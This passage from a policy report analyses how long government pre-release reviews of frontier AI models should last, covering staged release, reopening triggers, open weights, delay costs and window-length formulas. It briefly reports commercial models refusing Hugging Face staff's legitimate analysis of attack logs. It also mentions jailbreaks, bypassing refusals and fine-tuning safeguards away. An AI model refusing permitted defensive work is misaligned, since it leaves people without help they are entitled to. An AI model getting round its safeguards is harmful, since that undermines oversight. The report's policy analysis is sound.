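This would fix most of what went wrong with GPT-5.6, but the fourth outcome is a weakness. If reviewers can choose a "bounded delay" on day 30 and again when that delay ends, the review period has no real maximum. Merger law allows only one second request, and a similar limit here would prevent repeated delays. Limited deployment also needs an end date, because a model could otherwise stay with 20 partners for a year without anyone having formally restricted it.

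If models can be released when the review window expires, the government also needs a lawful way to stop a dangerous one, and its existing powers are poorly suited to this. Export controls worked against Fable 5 within a day, but their legal basis is disputed. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which amounts to licensing without a law. Conner would still keep a power to intervene. He writes that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. De Mooy's deadline and Conner's temporary power would work much better together than either would alone.

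Conner mainly fears favouritism. He imagines the government secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's. He offers no evidence that officials chose GPT-5.6's partners on political grounds, but outsiders can't rule it out without published criteria or a list of names. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have approved early access to frontier models, and thinks this list may be the most consequential part of the process because smaller firms and researchers have no standing to negotiate a place on it.

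The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for the list based on what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure. The paper also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

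These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, the agency whose judgement they are supposed to check. They may therefore find it easier to contradict a developer than the NSA. The paper concedes that another assessor adds time, without estimating how many days, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and contracts. Even a five-day handover would use a sixth of a 30-day window, so the assessors should work alongside the NSA's testers from the first day.

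Some critics doubt that the government had any standards to publish in June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the administration didn't seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with a broad release. A written list of outcomes wouldn't solve that problem, but requiring the government to give reasons would quickly expose it.

### The government's case for secrecy and discretion

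The administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to Kundu (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. When the preview began, the order was only 24 days old and the framework wasn't due for another five weeks. It was reasonable for officials to improvise, since the only alternative was to let a model they believed was as capable as Mythos go straight to the public.

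A broader argument for discretion is that a fixed list of tests reflects the dangers of earlier models. Officials who can act only on listed grounds may have to let a model that poses a new kind of danger go on sale. Flexible reviews can also be quick; the one for GPT-5.6 took 13 days.

These are good reasons to give officials room for judgement, but they don't justify hiding the procedure. The FDA generally keeps trial applications confidential, and the merger agencies keep companies' filings confidential, yet both publish their deadlines and the grounds on which they can act. The merger agencies also report the number of notifications and second requests to Congress each year. De Mooy cites export controls as another precedent, where the government published the encryption key length that brought a product under the rules but classified how it assessed the product.

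Unpublished conditions also create problems for the next developer. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, his letter listed commitments from Anthropic, including proactively looking for security risks, coordinating with the government on future models and reporting malicious activity. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, without the public explanation that accompanies many export restrictions. Another company can't tell whether the same commitments would be enough for its own model. The Atlantic Council wants quick executive reforms followed by legislation, because a later president could undo the reforms as easily as this one made them.

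### Staged release as a way to gather evidence

A reviewer who runs out of time can choose a staged release instead of a full release or none. One group gets the model first, and its experience can inform the decision about whether to release it to everyone else.

How much a stage can reveal depends on how many people use the model and how. Suppose 20 partners each run 100 sessions a day for 13 days, which makes 26,000 sessions, and a certain failure occurs independently in one session out of 10,000. The chance that it occurs at least once is

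$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{26{,}000} \approx 93\%$$

A short preview has a less than 3% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a million sessions. After release, if a million people each used the model once a day, that failure would occur about once a day. A short preview is therefore good for finding common problems but likely to miss rare ones.

Trusted partners also rarely try to misuse the model, so a preview with little misuse is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop criminals once the model is public. Reviewers still need hired attackers to test for that. The preview gives much better evidence about whether the safeguards interfere with ordinary work, which is largely what OpenAI wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview.

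OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by function as well as by customer. It reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access to these capabilities later through a programme called Daybreak.

Under this arrangement, a novelist or an accountant doesn't have to wait while reviewers study a hacking skill that neither will use, and the reviewers get more time to study the capabilities that worry them. The weakness is that the dangerous skill is still in the model that everyone uses. If someone finds a reliable way around the refusals, the public gets the restricted functions all at once, so evaluators should test the barrier between the two versions first.

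A staged release also needs conditions for moving to the next stage, written before the first stage starts. For Heron, these might be at least 20,000 sessions, no unexplained action outside the model's permitted scope, and a fix for every bypass testers have found. If the only condition is a date, the limited release just schedules the rollout and gives the reviewer no reason to stop it.

### Which events should reopen a review

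After general release, the evidence keeps changing, and so may the product. Four kinds of event can justify reopening a finished review.

*Modifications* include further training and the removal of safeguards. The earlier rules on modified models can serve as a trigger for these. *New tools* can change what a system does without changing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol launched with an "ultra" mode, in which it uses subagents to speed up complex work. If a developer added such a mode three months after a review, the weights would be the same but the old scores would probably be too low. De Mooy similarly notes that the risk of a system of interacting models depends on which tools and data the agents can reach and how one agent's failure spreads to others. Reviewers should therefore record which tools and permissions an approval covers.

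*Outside findings* need a threshold, because people post supposed jailbreaks of every popular model within hours. An agency could require that a second tester reproduce the result and that it go beyond what other public models can do. Findings from established evaluators deserve a quicker response. The UK AI Security Institute published its full account of Astra's simulated attacks on software suppliers 25 days after the model's limited release. Under most post-release windows, an agency would want a first answer sooner than that, but 25 days is far too early to treat the matter as closed.

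*Incidents* should include near misses. Drug law again has a useful rule, which links reporting during a trial to the FDA's power to stop it. A company must report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction to its drug within 15 days, or seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The FDA can then place a hold on a trial it had allowed to begin. An AI agency that receives incident reports should likewise have the power to reopen a review.

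A reopened review should cover only what has changed and have its own deadline. The default should also change, because customers now depend on the model. Hospitals and banks may have built it into their systems, and switching it off without warning can cause harm. The model should normally stay available while reviewers look at the new evidence, unless they find a specific and serious danger. They could then disable one function, restrict new customers or withdraw the model, in that order of preference. Developers would need protection from an agency that reopens reviews whenever it dislikes a company, so the agency should identify the new event that justifies each reopening.

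### Why open weights leave no second chance

None of these measures works once a developer has published a model's weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can repair a safeguard for every user in an afternoon. But people with their own copies can ignore the repair, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards through further training.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later. Between the two dates, the company controlled access to the model and could have fixed a serious flaw, blocked a dangerous customer or withdrawn K3. Publishing the weights permanently ended that control. Markets reacted to the launch within two trading days, but a regulator guided by that reaction would have focused on the launch when the publication of the weights mattered more.

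An interval like this is valuable because outsiders can start testing as soon as a hosted version appears. Artificial Analysis had ranked K3 by the day after its launch. With 20 business days between launch and publication, a reviewer could run several rounds of tests and see how people actually use the model before the decision became irreversible. Evaluators should also test a copy they have fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, since somebody will do the same within days of publication.

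Review rules should treat a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights as separate releases, each with its own default. The hosted version could go ahead when the review window expires, while the weights would wait for an explicit decision. The developer should be able to ask a court to set a deadline for that decision, so that the agency can't block publication by doing nothing.

The strongest objection is that an American waiting rule wouldn't bind Moonshot, a Chinese company. If a comparable Chinese model is already available for download, holding back an American one for weeks protects hardly anyone and loses its developer users. Reviewers should therefore ask what a model's weights would add to those already available. An ordinary model may add almost nothing, and they could clear it in a few days. They should take longer over a model with a dangerous skill that no open-weight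 model yet has, because its publication can't be undone and every later fine-tuned version can inherit the skill.

### The last day of a window

The table shows how these rules apply to a general release if reviewers have a clear legal power to restrict a model and can extend the window once.

| Evidence on the last day | Model on the developer's computers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tests finished, no serious finding | Release | Publish |
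| Tests unfinished because the reviewer was slow, nothing alarming so far | Release, and finish the tests afterwards | Wait; the developer can ask a court to set a date |
| Tests unfinished because the developer withheld something | Wait, with the clock stopped | Wait, with the clock stopped |
| An early result suggests a severe danger, and a named test could settle it | Partners only, for one fixed extension | Wait for one fixed extension |
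| A dangerous function that tested safeguards can contain | Release without that function | Wait until the developer has removed the skill from the model itself |
| A severe danger that no available safeguard contains | Restrict, with written reasons, a right of appeal and a date for a new decision | The same |

The second row is the hardest to accept because it allows a model to be released before anyone has finished checking it. The alternative is to let an understaffed agency delay every model indefinitely. If the extension in the fourth row ends without an answer, the reviewer must choose between release and a formal restriction, and a court can examine the reasons. Under the present American order, officials could only ask a developer to follow the stricter rows or use a power such as export controls.

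## Weighing a longer window against the cost of delay

Reviewers can almost always use more time, but the delay burdens other people. A regulator choosing the length of a window has to weigh that burden against the harm that further testing is likely to prevent.

### Who pays for the wait

During a delay, users go without whatever the new model can do that the best existing one can't. Over a month, this difference is usually small. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161.3. The increase is about 1.3 points every 30 days, while the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score is about 12 points wide. Most users would hardly notice a 30-day wait, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose problem the older model can't quite solve.

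Developers worry more about losing their lead. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but the 17 models that have led since stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day window is about three-fifths of that median.

Whether a developer loses three-fifths of its lead depends on how long its rivals must wait. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, would launch on 1 March and a rival's better model on 19 April, 49 days later. A 30-day wait cuts Heron's lead to 19 days if the rival is exempt, but the lead stays at 49 days if both must wait. A developer therefore loses most when a competitor is exempt from review or gets through it faster.

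The seven-week figure also slightly understates how long leads last, because Epoch counts even the smallest rise in the score as a change of leader. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the jumps between leaders are smaller than they were in GPT-4's time.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months and always by at least four, according to Epoch AI. If a 30-day wait applied only to American companies, they would lose about a seventh of the average lead, or a quarter of the smallest. The lead would shrink only for publicly available models, because the companies would have their models in-house throughout and the government would have access during the review.

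Smaller firms have fewer resources to cover a delay. A large developer can sell its existing models while it waits, but a start-up with one product and 12 months of cash would use up about 8% of that cash during a 30-day delay. Small customers can also fall behind larger ones that get the model early as trusted partners.

Defenders of computer systems may have the strongest complaint about delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while the public had no access to the model. The American order puts the government's 30 days before partner release, so a full-length review would delay this kind of work by a month.

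The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how delaying a model's release could hinder an emergency response. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own computers. Z.ai had released it on 16 June, so a 30-day hold would have lasted until 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An older open model might also have worked, but nobody has compared older models with GLM-5.2 on the same records.

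### GovAI's record of delayed releases

The best evidence on how regulation delays AI models comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Relative to their US releases, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

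The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, or 82%. (They seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% plus 7% of 375 is about 67.) In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers relied on public sources, in which a company may blame a regulator when its own product is unfinished. The report hasn't gone through formal peer review.

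The delays varied greatly. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-scoring model on Epoch's index, although programmers there could build on the model as soon as Americans could. The UK never had to wait for a model that was leading the index. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports much longer delays for products built on models, of nine months for Google's AI Overviews and 18 months for Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

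Most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the law's wording can't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applies to language models. Arnal makes a similar argument about Meta in *AI at Risk in the EU*. The UK quickly decided that the company could train its model, while EU countries interpreted the same law in contradictory ways.

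None of these delays came from a review window. In many cases, companies were waiting for regulators that had set no date for an answer. A fixed 30-day window would have been less than half as long as the wait for the Claude 3 Opus app, and Anthropic could have planned around it. GovAI's findings therefore support giving developers a quick, clear answer more than they support any particular window length.

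They also can't show how much the EU AI Act will delay models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies held back a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. Europeans had more trouble with models that American companies released only to selected organisations and, in June, with American export controls on Fable 5. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

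*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb reply, according to TechRepublic, that developers should make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy. Both can be right, because a delay that stops a company from misusing personal data has a benefit as well as a drawback. GovAI measured only the delay, not any benefit from it.

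How much a regional delay helps also depends on the danger. A European delay can protect Europeans' personal data, but it does little against hackers, who can attack a Belgian hospital from a country where the model is on sale. When only one region delays a model for a cyber review, its users go without the model's benefits for the whole review and get only part of the protection that a worldwide delay would provide.

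### Whether waiting delays attackers or defenders

The best argument for holding a model back is that defenders can use the time. Landolt and colleagues treat this as a game in which the developer first chooses when an attacker and a defender each get the model. The attacker then races to exploit a set of software flaws before the defender can repair them. The attacker has fewer steps to complete, because the defender has to test each repair, ship it and wait for users to install it.

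One paper finds that giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time doesn't help the defenders and can hurt them. It also finds that giving defenders the model first does help, and that the best length for this head start balances the harm avoided against the cost to the developer of releasing late. Software companies already use a similar compromise for individual flaws. A researcher who finds one typically gives the company 90 days to fix it, with a possible 30 more, before telling the public.

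However, the game assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until public release. Its estimates of what each model can do also come from a panel of language models, so they are a weak basis for choosing how many days the review window should last.

Commey drops the assumption that attackers have to wait. A state agency or a well-funded gang might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or download a comparable foreign model, while a small hospital can do none of these. Withholding a model could therefore delay the hospital's access more than the gang's.

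His model compares four policies: controlled access through the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with hardly any. Skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at an average rate of $\lambda_S$ per year. As this rate rises, controlled access prevents less harm but keeps denying defenders the model, so the comparison with open release can change sign. In the simplest version it does so at

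$$\lambda_S^* = \rho \, \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the discount rate, which sets how quickly future costs and benefits lose weight. The ratio $\theta$ is the advantage of controlled access when attackers have no other route to the capability, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start.

With Commey's illustrative $\rho$ of 0.35 and an invented $\theta$ of 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 per year, so open release is better if attackers would need less than about 23 months on average to find a substitute. If control prevents more harm and $\theta$ is 0.8, that cutoff falls to about nine months.

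If $\theta$ is 1 or more, controlled access is better however quickly skilled attackers find substitutes, as can happen when open release would enable many unskilled criminals or cause large, irreversible losses. If $\theta$ is zero or negative, the other benefits of openness are large enough that open release is better even if attackers could never find a substitute.

For review windows, Commey's most useful result concerns early access for defenders. It gives the chance that a typical selected defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before public release:

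$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)T}\right)$$

$T$ is the length of the head start in years, and $\mu$ is the yearly rate at which defenders get protection working. Commey's baseline has $\mu = 2.5$, which means defenders take nearly five months on average, and $\lambda_S = 0.95$, which means attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute. With those values, a 30-day head start succeeds 18% of the time and a 90-day one 42% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute before defenders have protection working.

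Over 30 days, the attackers' speed has little effect on the defenders' chance of success. If attackers find substitutes more than twice as fast, at a rate of 2.2, that chance falls only from 18% to 17%. If defenders work twice as fast, it rises to nearly a third. A government that can't lengthen the head start could therefore achieve more by paying for repairs and helping small organisations install them.

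All these numbers depend on values nobody has measured. Commey ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%, though these shares are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when he widened the range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed it. At his baseline the best head start was 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

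The closest evidence on substitutes comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026 it reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a previous gap of six to ten months. This suggests that attackers are finding substitutes sooner, but the gap in test scores doesn't measure how long an attacker needs, since a model that is free to download may still be hard to run. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

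### Releases that change the rules although nobody uses them

The regulator discussed so far reacts to a model's dangers. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study a different problem, in which a company could gain from releasing a model that nobody ends up using.

In one simulation, two traders, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the rules of the market, such as whether the traders know how patient the other side is. In an example where the regulator wants the fairest result and four models are available, the best rules give a perfect fairness score of 1.00, with 0.49 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob.

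Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the old rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules with a fairness score of 0.990. Neither trader chooses the new model under those rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call Alice's gain from releasing an unused model the Poisoned Apple effect.

One study tested the effect of new releases by adding one model at a time to every possible set drawn from 13 models, using records of about 80,000 simulated games. Many releases helped one of the two simulated traders and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the simulated regulator had changed the rules and neither trader used the new model. The old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of all releases.

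The effect became more common when the regulator was given the power to ban one model. In bargaining games with fairness as the goal, it rose from 25.0% to 40.6% of these cases. The regulator had more combinations of rules and bans to choose from, so a new model was more likely to change which combination was best. The effect became rarer again when the regulator could ban many models.

This is weak evidence about how long a review should last. The simulation has no review period, and its regulator chooses trading rules without considering whether a model is dangerous. The regulator also knows every outcome in advance and can change the rules at no cost, which no real agency can do. The researchers tried every addition, so no company in the simulation decides to release a model to manipulate anyone. The 13 models include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well out of date. Shapira and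 colleagues present the results as controlled evidence and don't claim that the effect has occurred in a real market.

A government might shorten its review window for American open-weight models because a comparable foreign model is free to download. American developers would benefit even if hardly anyone used the foreign model. That effect wouldn't show up in usage figures, so officials who relax a rule in response to a new model should record why and check later whether the reason was sound.

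### A formula for the length of a window

A simple calculation shows how the costs and benefits combine. Suppose a model may have a serious flaw, and reviewers need $s$ days to set up before they can look for it. The chance that they find the flaw and somebody acts on it before the window closes after $T$ days is

$$1-e^{-(T-s)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ measures the pace of discovery. A larger $\tau$ means slower progress. If $B$ is the expected harm avoided when the review succeeds, and each day of delay costs $c$, the net gain from a window longer than $s$ is

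$$B\left(1-e^{-(T-s)/\tau}\right)-cT$$

Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. The best length is the point where the two are equal:

$$\frac{B}{\tau}\,e^{-(T-s)/\tau}=c \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=s+\tau\ln\frac{B}{c\tau}$$

For Heron, suppose that $s$ is 5 days, $\tau$ is 10 days, $B$ is $74 million and $c$ is $1 million a day. All four numbers are invented. With these values, reviewers have an even chance of success about seven days after they finish setting up. The best window is $5+10\ln 7.4$, or about 25 days.

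| Window | Chance of success | Harm avoided ($m) | Cost of delay ($m) | Net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 14 days | 59% | 43.9 | 14 | 29.9 |
| 20 days | 78% | 57.5 | 20 | 37.5 |
| 25 days | 86% | 64.0 | 25 | 39.0 |
| 30 days | 92% | 67.9 | 30 | 37.9 |
| 60 days | Over 99% | 73.7 | 60 | 13.7 |
| 90 days | Over 99% | 74.0 | 90 | −16.0 |

Near the best length, a few days either way make little difference. Windows of 20 and 30 days both lose less than 4% of the possible gain. The table can't settle the American argument over 14, 30 or 90 days, because its numbers are invented and other values would give a different answer, such as a $B$ large enough to make 90 days too short.

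Software engineers use much the same calculation to decide when to stop testing a program. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) uses a curve of the same shape, from Goel and Okumoto, for the number of faults that testers find over time. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), Goel and Okumoto's rule for choosing a release date implies that it is best to do no testing at all if delay is very expensive, and better not to use the program if faults after release are expensive enough compared with its usefulness.

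### When no window is worth having

The formula gives the best window length only if a window is better than none. If $B$ is at most $c\tau$ ($10 million in the example), even the first day of testing costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent.

A somewhat larger $B$ still doesn't justify a window, because the release also has to wait while the reviewers set up. With $B$ at $20 million, the formula gives a window of about 12 days, but that is $1.9 million worse than having no window. The window breaks even only when $B$ reaches about $23.6 million. If the reviewers set up in advance, without delaying the release, any $B$ above $10 million is enough. Early preparation can therefore make a short review of a moderately risky model worthwhile.

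The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Best window | Net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 days | 39.0 |
| Twice as much harm to avoid | 32 days | 106.1 |
| Somebody acts on only half of the findings | 18 days | 8.9 |
| Nobody acts on the findings | None | 0 |
| Reports take another week to understand | 32 days | 32.0 |
| Discovery takes twice as long ($\tau=20$) | 31 days | 22.8 |
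| Discovery takes four times as long ($\tau=40$) | 30 days | 4.4 |

Doubling the harm adds only about seven days, because by then the reviewers have already found most of what they are going to find.

Whether anyone acts on the findings matters much more. If nobody does, a 25-day window costs $25 million and prevents nothing, and a longer one only costs more. In the example, the window breaks even when somebody acts on about 32% of serious findings. The software version assumes that engineers start work on each fault as soon as they see it, but a regulator with no power to stop a release can't assume that anyone will act on its findings.

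If technical reports take another week to understand, and reviewers can't start useful tests until they understand them, $s$ rises from 5 days to 12. The best window grows by seven days and the net gain falls by $7 million. Keeping the old 25-day window would be worse, with a net gain of about $28.8 million, because reviewers would have only 13 days for testing. If they can run standard tests while they read, they avoid some of this loss.

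As discovery slows (higher $\tau$), the best window lengthens to about 32 days and then shortens because each extra day of review achieves less. If $\tau$ reaches 80, no window is worth having, and the money would do more good spent on better tests.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up costs and benefits that fall on different people. A developer may lose $25 million so that hospitals and banks avoid a much larger loss, and a delay that barely affects a large firm may put a small one out of business. A regulator could give some of these losses more weight than others, but the formula doesn't provide a way to set those weights.

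It also applies only to a window before release, and only if the model does no harm while it waits.

The daily cost $c$ is unlikely to stay constant. It may be low for the first two weeks and jump when a rival launches. If evaluators are scarce, a longer review of Heron also delays the next company's model, and $c$ should include the cost of that delay.

The curve approaches certainty as the window gets longer, but some flaws appear only after millions of people use a model. If reviewers could find at most 70% of serious flaws before release, the regulator should multiply $B$ by 0.7. In the example, this shortens the best window by about 3.6 days.

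An agency could estimate $s$ and $\tau$ from dated records of its own reviews. $B$ is much harder to estimate because it depends on rare disasters that may never have happened. In this example, an estimate of $B$ that is ten times too low makes the window about 23 days too short, so two careful analysts could easily disagree about whether Heron needs 25 days or 48.
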